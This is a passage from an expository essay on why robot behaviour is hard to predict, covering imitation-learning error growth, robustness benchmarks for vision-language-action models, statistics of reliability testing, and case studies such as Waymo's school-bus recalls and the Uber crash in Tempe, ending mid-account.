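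Ross and colleagues also describe a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The robot runs its half-trained policy and makes mistakes. An expert labels each situation it reached with the correct action. The developers add these corrections to the data, train again and repeat. Over a task of T steps, the policy's total penalty then exceeds the expert's by at most about uTε′, plus a constant. Here ε′ is the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the penalty if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If u is 5 and ε′ is 0.001, the first term is 0.25 for 50 steps and 0.5 for 100, so doubling the length of the task only doubles this term. The policy has now learned what to do after drifting, so a mistake leads to a short detour instead of spoiling the rest of the task.

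This works only if the expert can recover from the robot's mistakes. An expert can bring the arm back from a 1 cm drift, but cannot do much about a broken glass. Then u may be as large as the number of steps left, and the bound is quadratic again. Corrections also take a lot of work, because somebody has to supervise a robot that is still making mistakes.

Both bounds treat an action as either right or wrong, like pressing a button. A joint angle is continuous, and a network will almost never match it exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if disturbances to the machine would die away on their own. In their proof, the demonstrations contain too little information to distinguish between two machines. The corrections that steady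 one machine make the other unstable, so a policy that copies the demonstrations closely will go wrong on one of them. In a simulation of such a machine, sending no commands eventually gave better results than any of the learned policies.

They chose the machine for its difficulty, and the theorem covers only fairly simple policies. Demonstrations that vary enough avoid the problem. Another common remedy is action chunking, in which the policy produces several movements at once and the robot carries them out before looking again. People often attribute its success to the policy making fewer decisions and so having fewer chances to go wrong. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) tests this explanation with policies that decide at every step, but from old observations. These policies did about as well as chunking, so the number of decisions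 cannot be the main reason. Predicting the demonstrator's actions from earlier states itself limits the error. In the worst case, an error can grow as 2ᴴ over H steps for an ordinary policy, and as (k + 1)^(H/k) for chunks of k movements. Over 16 steps, that is a factor of 65,536 for the ordinary policy and 81 for chunks of eight. Roboticists had by then been using chunking for about three years, knowing that it worked well but not agreeing on why.

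### Moving the camera and the soup

Many developers test their VLAs on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm, and the best models succeed more than 95% of the time. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except that the objects' positions differ by amounts too small to see. A high score is therefore only weak evidence that a model can handle distribution shift.

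Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed seven things about these tasks and ran ten models. They then built a benchmark of 10,030 variants, and *DIVA* (2026) notes that each evaluation runs every variant once. These are the success rates, in per cent, of three of the models under five of the changes:

| Model | No change | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed | Objects added or moved |
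|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 31.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 77.1 |

Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest were small, such as turning the camera by 2 to 10 degrees. Others moved the camera 15 to 75 degrees around the scene or up to twice as far away, and most owners of a working robot would expect changes that large to cause problems. The low scores for a changed starting pose are more worrying, because a robot arm in daily use will not always start from the same position.

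Rewording the instruction did little harm to the better models' performance, so Fei and colleagues suspected that the words had little effect on what the models did. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, models still tended to pick up the soup, and success fell almost to zero.

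Zhou and colleagues found much the same in OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 runs per task. A robot put the salad dressing in a basket almost identically whether it was told to do so or given the instruction "xxx". When they removed the bottle, the robot still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. Moving the objects reduced success rates to nearly zero, although π0.5 still had a 38% success rate in one group of tasks. Zhou and colleagues also say that tiny rewordings can severely reduce success, which is hard to reconcile with models that barely use the words. The effect of rewording may differ between models and tasks.

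These robots behaved like the tiny policy that reaches for the usual place. They failed, but in one sense they were very predictable, because anyone who had watched one reach for a missing bottle could have guessed what it would do when the bottle was 30 cm to the left. The people who predicted wrongly had taken a 95% score as evidence that the robot was looking for the bottle.

Changes can also interact. If moving the camera leaves 60% of a model's successes and changing the arm's starting position leaves 40%, both together would leave 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% if their effects were independent. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each single change and each pair of changes, and the pairs consistently did worse than such products, so testing each condition separately would have given too high a forecast. Premise 1 was about interactions between components, but these are between conditions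 inside a single component.

### Has the weakness shrunk?

It has shrunk considerably on LIBERO-Plus. π0 succeeded on 53.6% of the benchmark's variants, while *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 84.6% for its successor, π0.5. When the arm started in a new pose, the best model in the original comparison succeeded 46.2% of the time. A year later, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 96.2% for a model that its developers had fine-tuned (trained further) on the official demonstrations.

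The improvement is uneven. The same model succeeded on only 60.9% of variants with a moved camera, compared with about 76% for its best rival. With a changed layout, it succeeded on 58.4%. A model described in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) succeeded on 82.1% of variants with a changed layout, but only 66.0% with a new starting pose. The success rate of the model introduced in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural* fell by less than two percentage points with changes in lighting, background or sensor noise, but it fell to 9.8% when the camera moved. Developers report most of these figures for their own models, on a benchmark whose changes they know in advance.

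Results are less encouraging on *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark with different changes. It tested seven models with 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths, in 93,800 simulated runs. The models succeeded 79% to 97% of the time without disturbances and 40% to 63% with them. The best model, π0.5, fell from 97% to 63%. Hiding part of the camera's view did the most harm, cutting success rates to about a third of their usual level on average. Delaying the commands to the arm cut them to about half, and such delays can happen when a robot's computer slows down on a hot day.

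Two models can perform similarly in one test and very differently in a harder one. Under mild motion blur, π0.5 kept 67% of its usual success and a model called TBD-VLA kept about 68%. Under strong blur, TBD-VLA still kept about 68%, but π0.5 kept only 0.5%. Engineers could not have predicted this difference from the models' usual scores or from a test with mild blur. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the instruction, even in its mildest form, reduced the success of two models almost to zero, while five others kept 60% to 73% of theirs.

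*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) describes tasks that call for everyday reasoning, such as picking up an object that is partly hidden. No policy, including π0.5 and models with quite different designs, succeeded more than 30% of the time on any of these tasks, and the policies' failures were highly correlated. The correlation makes a new policy's failures somewhat easier to predict from those of existing ones, but it also means that a designer would gain little by installing a second policy as a backup.

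Almost all of these numbers come from simulation. Tests on physical robots seem to show that the same changes matter. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) summarizes earlier studies, which found that policies are usually more sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and to starting positions than to lighting or background. Real tests are slow, though, and developers run few of them. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026), for example, describes typically 10 to 20 trials per configuration, too few to measure a success rate precisely.

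Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) makes the strongest claim for real robots, that its model follows new instructions and does tasks that were never in its training data. The model has used unfamiliar kitchen appliances, and it has folded laundry with a robot for which the company had no laundry-folding data. If outsiders can confirm these results, they are difficult to explain by memorised positions alone. The company calls them only the first signs that the model can recombine its skills.

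### More data

Developers usually respond to distribution shift by training on more varied situations, and this often works. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional successful runs with varied conditions. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, and its overall rate rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. But with a new starting pose, its success rate rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. It is not obvious that anyone could have predicted which of these changes the extra data would help with more.

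Real robots benefit too. Weave, a company whose robots fold laundry, reports on Physical Intelligence's website that including its data in the early training of the π0.6 model reduced missed grasps by 42% and human interventions by 50%. Weave works with Physical Intelligence, so this is not an independent test. Results like these support the view that many surprises come from gaps in the data, which developers can fill once they know about them. However, they may discover a gap only when a robot makes a mistake, such as when the restaurant robot drops something.

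### Looking inside the network

Engineers might predict the robot's behaviour better if they could examine the network as well as watching the robot. If they could find the numbers in the network that represent the position of the glass, they could check them before the arm moved.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), looked for patterns of activity inside OpenVLA and π0 that correspond to words, and found some related to speed and direction. By strengthening these patterns while the model was running, they changed how a robot moved, both in simulation and on a real arm, without retraining the model. So at least some of the patterns inside a VLA have a meaning people can recognize and influence what the robot does. Engineers are still far from being able to predict what the robot will do in a new restaurant, since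 an engineer who has found the pattern for "slow" may not know what else affects the speed.

*Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) proposes a score, calculated from a model's internal numbers, as a stand-in for how often a policy will succeed. The researchers sometimes calculate it before the model has had any training on robots. They compare the scores with measured success rates, including those of five policies on real robot arms in a kitchen, a workroom, a bedroom and an office. If the score proves reliable, it would help developers choose between models before spending money on robot trials. It would predict only a success rate, so they would still have to run the policy to find out what it does with a particular glass.

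## What testing can and cannot show

Engineers who cannot tell from a policy's weights how it will handle a glass can still run the policy and watch what it does. According to Premise 3, such tests cover too few situations before release. Firms test less than they could because of cost and deadlines, but even unlimited money would not let them establish everything by testing.

### Long runs without a failure

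Suppose each delivery by the restaurant robot fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n deliveries all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, n deliveries without a failure would happen less than one time in 20, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. After 1,000 deliveries without a failure, the manager can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 fail. At 200 deliveries a week, a rate just below that limit would still mean more than two failures a month.

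The formula also works for hours. To show that the robot fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, the manager needs 30,000 hours without a failure. Twenty robots running ten hours a day add up to 200 hours a day, so the test takes 150 days. If one failure occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.74, and the test takes about 237 days.

A robot that is more reliable than required can still fail during its test. Suppose its true failure rate is one per 100,000 hours, a tenth of the maximum the manager allows. Its chance of running for 30,000 hours without a failure is e^(−0.3), or 74%, so about a quarter of such tests would include a failure.

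### Very rare failures

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same reasoning to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

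Aircraft software has to meet a stricter standard, often no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342 years with a thousand copies running nonstop. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no feasible amount of testing could show this. Some engineers hoped to avoid the problem by having separate teams write several versions of a program and multiplying the versions' small failure rates. Butler and Finelli objected that multiplying the rates assumes the versions fail independently, and that nobody can check that assumption without testing for just as long.

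Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose an observer considers every failure rate equally likely beforehand and then sees the system run for T hours without failing. The chance that it survives another t hours is T/(T + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 91% chance of surviving another 100 but only an even chance of surviving another 1,000. An observer with good reasons to trust the design can start from a more favourable assumption, but the resulting confidence comes largely from those reasons rather than the test.

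### Why the real failure rate may be higher

All these calculations assume that the robot stays the same. If the developers release new software every six weeks, the 20 restaurant robots run each version for only 8,400 hours, which is only enough to show that the version fails less than once in 2,800 hours. The developers can argue that hours from earlier versions still count after a small change, but they need other evidence that the change's effects are small too.

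The calculations also assume that the tests resemble real use. Suppose the robot fails once in 100,000 hours when the restaurant is quiet and once in 1,000 hours when it is crowded. If only 1% of the test hours are crowded, the robot has a 55% chance of getting through 30,000 test hours without a failure. If 20% of the hours in service are crowded, it will fail about once in 4,800 hours, twice the rate the manager thought he had ruled out.

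Rare situations are a further problem because together they are common. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd situation, such as a balloon tied to a chair, and each occurs once in 100,000 hours on average. The robot will meet one of them about every 100 hours. In 30,000 hours of testing it will meet about 300, but any particular kind has only a 26% chance of turning up. Even if the developers prepare the robot perfectly for every kind they saw, in service it will still meet a kind that testing missed about every 135 hours. Most of those encounters may be harmless, but the developers will have no test results showing which ones are.

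### Testing combinations

Instead of waiting for odd situations to occur, testers can create them. Combinatorial testing is a way to choose a small set of tests that still covers many combinations. For example, these four tests of the restaurant robot cover every pair of conditions, although there are eight possible combinations:

| Test | Lighting | Floor | Aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bright | Dry | Empty |
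| 2 | Bright | Wet | Crowded |
| 3 | Dim | Dry | Crowded |
| 4 | Dim | Wet | Empty |

The saving grows quickly as factors are added. Ten factors with three values each have 59,049 combinations, but about 15 tests can cover every pair of values. Testing each factor on its own would take 21 tests, one with normal conditions and two for each factor, and would miss every interaction between factors. The four tests in the table would still miss a failure that occurs only in dim light, on a wet floor and in a crowded aisle.

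How much this matters depends on how many factors usually combine to cause a failure. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined failure reports from medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. One or two factors triggered about 97% of the failures in the medical devices and about 70% in the web server. No failure needed more than six. This suggests that testers can find nearly all such failures without trying every combination.

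The method is harder to apply to robots in open surroundings. A web browser has a fixed list of settings, but a tester has to work out which conditions in a restaurant might affect a robot and choose which values of each to test. Lighting varies continuously, and a tester who picks "bright" and "dim" assumes that the robot behaves similarly at every level in between. This is risky, as one model in the last section performed fairly well on mildly blurred images but almost never succeeded on strongly blurred ones. For this reason, testers of ordinary software try values on either side of each boundary, but Chur and colleagues found no robotics papers about that technique.

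A robot's behaviour also depends on what happened earlier. The map crash in Navigation2 occurred only when a laser scan arrived while another routine was deleting the map, and a list of settings would not include that timing. The NIST finding covers only failures that someone noticed and explained, so it probably leaves out some that required a combination of many factors.

### Deciding whether the robot did the right thing

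A test is useful only if someone can tell whether the robot passed, and the means of deciding this is called a test oracle. For a program that adds numbers, the oracle can be a table of correct sums. But a robot that meets a waiter in an aisle could be right to wait, back up or go round, and two experienced waiters might disagree about which is best.

Testers can avoid part of the problem by checking properties that should hold in every run. Chur and colleagues describe a tool called HAROS that could do this for the restaurant robot. The developers would write rules, for example that no speed command may exceed 0.8 metres per second, and that a message announcing the start of a delivery must be followed by one reporting success or failure. The tool would then vary the timing, order and content of messages to look for a sequence that breaks a rule. In another project, researchers generated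 random virtual crop fields and used such rules to find navigation failures in a farm robot.

Metamorphic testing compares several runs instead of judging one. A tester may not know the best route to Table 3, but knows that blocking an aisle should never make the best route shorter. If the route does get shorter, the planner has a fault, although the tester doesn't know which of the two routes was wrong.

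These methods catch only violations of the rules that somebody wrote. The oracle may also share a fault with the robot. In the delivery test described earlier, the robot must stop within 0.3 metres of the table. If the tester gets the distance from the robot's own localization program and that program is wrong by a metre, the robot can pass while standing in the wrong place. An overhead camera avoids this problem but adds to the cost of every test.

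### Simulation and the reality gap

A simulator always has the robot's exact position, and it can produce test hours quickly. If a company runs 100 copies of the restaurant robot's software at ten times normal speed, it gets 30,000 test hours in 30 hours. But the resulting bound on the failure rate applies only to the simulated robot in the simulated restaurant.

Chur and colleagues attribute the reality gap between simulation and the world to causes including friction, materials that deform, mechanical wear and badly calibrated sensors, and add that modelling how people move is often infeasible. The steel block that stopped almost 5 cm short of the standard model's prediction is a small example of this gap. More simulated hours do not reduce it, because a robot will never slip on a wet floor in a simulator that has none.

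The Japanese company ispace lost a robotic lunar lander this way on 26 April 2023. According to the company's analysis the following month, the events were as follows:

1. On its way to the landing site, the lander flew over the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 km. Its radar correctly reported that the height above ground had suddenly increased.
2. The software compared this with its own estimate of the height. Because the difference was so large, it decided that the radar had failed and ignored its readings from then on.
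3. The lander descended according to its own estimate. When that reached zero, the lander was still about 5 km up.
4. It continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell.

In lunar gravity, a fall from 5 km takes about 80 seconds and reaches a speed of roughly 127 metres per second. ispace had simulated the landing many times, but it had changed the landing site after completing the main design review in February 2021. The simulations did not adequately account for the terrain on the approach to the new site.

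The accident was foreseeable, since orbiting spacecraft had mapped the Moon's surface and simulating the new route could have revealed the drop. It also complicates the lesson from Schiaparelli, whose inquiry board recommended that software reject impossible jumps in height. Such checks depend on their designers' assumptions about the terrain. The ispace lander had a similar check to protect it from a faulty radar, and it rejected a jump that was real.

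### What researchers have studied

For their review of robot testing, Chur and colleagues ran a search that returned 21,068 results. They kept 198 papers after filtering and added 49 found by hand. Of these 247 papers, 43 were mainly about testing in simulation and 13 about testing on real robots. Only seven were about integration tests, which check whether components work together. Four were about testing a whole robot from end to end, and three were about testing small units of code. Another 41 described ways of testing robots in the places where they work.

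Seven papers out of 247 is less than 3%, which is surprisingly few if failures often come from how components interact. But the review counts papers, and a company's engineers can run integration tests every day without publishing anything. Sorting the papers also required judgement, and two of the reviewers agreed on only half of the 60 titles they both read independently. The numbers are therefore better evidence of what interests researchers than of how well companies test.

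The reviewers found no robotics papers on load testing, in which testers increase demand on a system until it stops responding properly. The San Francisco power cut was in effect an unplanned load test of Waymo's remote workers.

### Comparing two policies

Developers of learned policies often want to know only which of two is better, but even this takes more runs than many of them do. If one policy succeeds in 18 of 20 runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. If the other succeeds in 15 of 20, the developers cannot confidently say that it is worse. They would need about 100 runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 90% and 75%.

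Engineers can also mislead themselves by checking results as they come in and stopping the test when one policy is ahead. With five such checks, the risk of declaring a difference between two equally good policies rises from 5% to about 14%.

The Toyota Research Institute tried to avoid these mistakes in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). Its staff ran the policies on real robots in random order, without knowing which policy they were testing. Each policy typically had 50 runs per task on the real robots and 200 in simulation. The researchers reported the range of plausible success rates instead of a single figure, and used statistical tests that remain valid when people check the results before all the runs are finished. When the results were pooled across tasks, policies trained on many tasks and then fine-tuned on one did better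 than policies trained only on that one.

Even careful testing leaves a good deal of uncertainty. If a policy succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. That range applies only to the tasks and rooms in the test, so it does not account for changes such as someone moving the camera.

### Robotaxi crash rates

Robotaxi fleets are the best evidence that experience can settle questions about rare failures. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes per million miles with those of human drivers:

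| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It takes its own crash data from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The figures for human drivers come from police reports and mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways, and are weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most.

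The result for injuries does not depend much on the method. Waymo raises the human injury rate because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The serious-injury figure is based on far fewer crashes. The published percentages imply that Waymo had about three, where human drivers would have had about 58. With a count of three, the long-run average could plausibly be as high as nearly nine, which would still be 85% below the human figure.

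Waymo produced these figures itself, but outsiders can check many of them. It publishes the underlying data, and its researchers have described its methods in peer-reviewed journals. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) mentions analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI that support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. The reinsurer Swiss Re has compared insurance claims, though in collaboration with Waymo. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have reservations because the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo also acknowledges that it cannot adjust for the time of day and that its main cities get little or no snow.

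Deaths remain harder to assess. Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, and even that would show only that they were no worse than average. Waymo's fleet has now driven almost exactly that distance, but its comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. The miles also come from many versions of the software, so the rates cover the fleet's whole history rather than just the version on the road today.

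This is still strong evidence against the view that nobody can predict what such a complex robot will do, since it provides a good basis for forecasting the number of injury crashes in Phoenix next year. It does not refute Premise 3, though, because almost all of it came from vehicles already in service, not from tests before release. Waymo itself describes the data as a retrospective check and uses other methods to decide whether new software is ready.

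### Passing school buses

In the United States, drivers must usually stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove past it. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars were already programmed to move out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes misclassified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car drove on.

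By this account, it was an interaction failure. The feature for giving way was sensible in itself and had not changed, but a change elsewhere in the software made it act at the wrong time. Safe miles with the previous release were therefore poor evidence that the new one was safe.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. The company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and then recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations in about 14 million miles of driving over seven weeks, or one per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, ordinary test driving would have needed about 3.5 million miles for a 95% chance of at least one citation. A tester who staged encounters with a school bus might have found the problem in an afternoon, but only if the tester happened to reproduce the circumstances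 in which the software treated the car as being in the way.

Waymo's explanation may be incomplete. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that Atlanta's public schools had recorded six cases since May, three months before the release that Waymo blames. Austin's school district documented 19 cases, and NPR reports that a student was still in the road in one of them. NHTSA opened an investigation in October because of media reports, according to its summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

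The fix did not end the problem. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No" and the car drove on, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigators. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked in November 2026, because most of the known violations had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

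Waymo knew of no collisions from the behaviour described in its recall, so these violations would not appear in its crash rates. A fleet can have a very low and quite predictable crash rate while its cars do things their designers neither intended nor foresaw.

### Floods, roadworks and a hidden police officer

Two more recalls followed in the first half of 2026, the first of which was the flood recall mentioned earlier. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo explained that the car had detected the water but only slowed down, because on faster roads the software did not always stop for a flooded lane. The recall covered software going back to March 2022, but the report describes only one event, on 20 April 2026. Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive while it worked on a permanent fix.

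NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in which cars drove into freeway construction zones: one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Failures that bunch like this are clearly not independent, so they violate an assumption of the formula for clean runs. Cars with the same software that meet the same closed lane are likely to make the same mistake, so a thousand cars driving past one set of cones provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials.

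Waymo had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. In November, California barred the cars from its freeways after a series of such incidents, and Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the country. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company then filed two further recalls. One was for closed freeway lanes, and Waymo had not yet finished the remedy. The other followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer directing traffic and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Combinatorial testing could have found that problem in advance only if somebody had included an officer being blocked from view among the factors to test.

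These recalls support Premise 3. Waymo chose its own cities and mapped them beforehand, which should have made surprises less likely, but once its cars were in service it kept finding kinds of failure that its earlier tests had not led it to correct.

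## Why cost and deadlines cut testing short

Waymo could have staged more encounters with school buses, floods and roadworks before it released its software. Every company that makes robots stops testing while there is still more to learn, usually because further tests cost money and take time.

### What an hour of testing is worth

Suppose the makers of the restaurant robot have tested it for 2,000 hours. Another hour would cost $500 in wages and equipment and would prevent $800 of harm on average by exposing faults. But the firm would bear only $400 of that harm, through compensation, repairs and lost customers. Scalded diners, their insurers and the restaurants would bear the rest. The firm stops testing because the hour would cost it $100 more than it saved, even though the firm and the others together would gain $300. Economists call the $400 of harm borne by others an externality, a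 cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision.

Early tests expose the most common faults, so each later hour tends to prevent less harm. Suppose hour number h prevents $1,600,000/h of harm, which is $800 at 2,000 hours. After 1,600 hours, the firm's half falls to $500, the cost of an hour of testing, and a firm that knew this would stop there. Society would benefit from further testing until the whole amount falls to $500, at 3,200 hours. The missing 1,600 hours would cost $800,000 and prevent about $1.1 million of harm (1,600,000 × ln 2).

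Delay widens the gap between how much testing the firm does and how much would be best for society. If the firm tests for 40 hours a week and loses $20,000 in profit for each week of delay, the delay adds $500 to the cost of each hour of testing. That brings the total to $1,000 an hour, so the firm stops after 800 hours. Society may lose less than the firm does from the delay, because a rival might sell its own robots in the meantime.

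A firm can be right to stop testing before it has found every fault. Even at 3,200 hours some faults remain, but finding them would cost more than the harm they cause. The calculation assumes that the firm can estimate how much harm an hour of testing prevents. Nobody can do this well for kinds of failure they haven't thought of, and a firm that leaves these out of its estimate will test too little even if it has to pay for all the harm.

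### What robot engineers say

Afzal and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners from 11 companies and institutions, but left two out of the analysis because they worked mainly on software unrelated to robots. Several of the other ten relied on field tests, in which the whole robot runs in a place like the one where it will work. These tests take a lot of labour, and if the robot breaks down, the company also pays people to wait for the repair. They can be dangerous too. One engineer described a robot arm that moved unexpectedly and hit a tester's knee.

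Robots and testers are also scarce. The test team at one multinational company received tens to hundreds of requests a day and had to choose among them. An engineer at a start-up said it was cheaper to pay an intern to test the robot by hand than to build a camera system that could judge the results. That can make sense, because if automating a test costs $30,000 and each manual run costs $100, automation saves money only after 300 runs. But a team that tests by hand pays for every repeat, so it has a reason to repeat fewer tests when the software changes.

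Two of the ten said sponsors and clients pressed them to deliver quickly and discouraged them from spending time on tests. Another thought roboticists cared more about "making cool things" than about software quality.

Simulation could make many tests cheaper, but five of the engineers did not think it was realistic enough. One said that the team tested some of its algorithms in the real world even though simulation was the best way to test them. The reality gap gives engineers good reason to be cautious. Still, Afzal and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that developers could have reproduced many real robot bugs in simulation, so teams that avoid simulation may be missing cheap tests that work.

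Ten interviews can show that these pressures exist, but not how common they are, and Afzal and colleagues make no claim about that. They recruited some participants through earlier ones, who may have recommended people with similar views. Engineers may also prefer to blame their clients for a lack of tests. In a later survey of 82 robotics developers, *Simulation for Robotics Test Automation* (2021), the same group found that 85% used simulation for testing, although many complained about its realism and cost. Fewer developers therefore probably avoid simulation entirely than the interviews suggest.

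A team that cannot run every test has to rank them. In *We know how to build smarter robots*, Kolhar (2026) criticizes a common method, failure mode and effects analysis. Engineers score each possible failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. A rare catastrophe that is easy to detect scores 10 × 1 × 1 = 10, the same as a rare, minor failure that is hard to detect (1 × 1 × 10), so a hurried team that followed the scores would give both the same priority. The method also ranks only the failures that somebody has listed.

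### Deadlines

Most full-system testing comes near the end of a project, so delays elsewhere reduce the time for it. Suppose a 52-week project allows 40 weeks for building the robot and 12 for testing it. If building takes 20% longer than planned, it uses 48 weeks and leaves only four for testing, unless the delivery date moves.

In 2008, Lin and colleagues warned about two deadlines that the US Congress had set for the armed forces. A third of operational deep-strike aircraft were to be unmanned by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. They feared that the deadlines would cause a "rush to market" and lead to inadequate design or programming. They also described a "first-generation" problem, in which nobody will know exactly what errors autonomous robots make until they have made them. Haste is especially risky with a first model, because its designers have no record from an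 earlier model to learn from.

It is hard to say whether they were right about the deadlines. The law described the targets as goals, and the armed forces missed the one for ground vehicles by a wide margin. When a project runs late, its managers can test less, deliver less or deliver later, and the military evidently did not put the date above everything else. A deadline is more likely to cut testing when lateness would be ruinous, as it would be for a start-up about to run out of money.

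### When anomalies become normal

Organizations can also stop looking for a problem because they have got used to its symptoms. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings. They studied the damage, decided that it left a large enough safety margin, and the flights continued. When later flights caused more damage, the engineers judged it against the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

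The same could happen with the restaurant robot. Suppose its developers approve a new release if its stopping distance is at most 10% longer than the previous release's. After seven releases, the stopping distance could be 1.1⁷, or about 1.95, times the original, even though every release passed the check. The developers could avoid this by comparing every release with the original specification.

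A run of successes makes teams more likely to cut testing short. Space shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew before the Challenger accident. By the 3/n formula for n flights without a loss, that record is compatible with losing about one flight in eight.

The firm in the earlier example knows that another hour of testing would protect other people but declines to pay for it. In Vaughan's account, by contrast, the shuttle's engineers and managers mostly followed their own rules and believed the risk was acceptable. Schedule pressure may also have played a part, since some of the booster engineers objected the night before the launch and managers overruled them. But if an organization sincerely expects to cause no harm, making it pay for harm will not change its behaviour much.

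### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added its own sensors and software to the car, a Volvo. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. This account comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

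1. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, about 107 metres ahead. The car was travelling at 44 miles per hour. The software classified her as a vehicle.
2. Over the next four seconds, the software repeatedly changed her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. At each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it never worked out that she was crossing the road. It predicted that she would stay where she was or move along the next lane.
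3. With 1.5 seconds left, it treated her as a stationary object partly in its lane and planned to steer round her.
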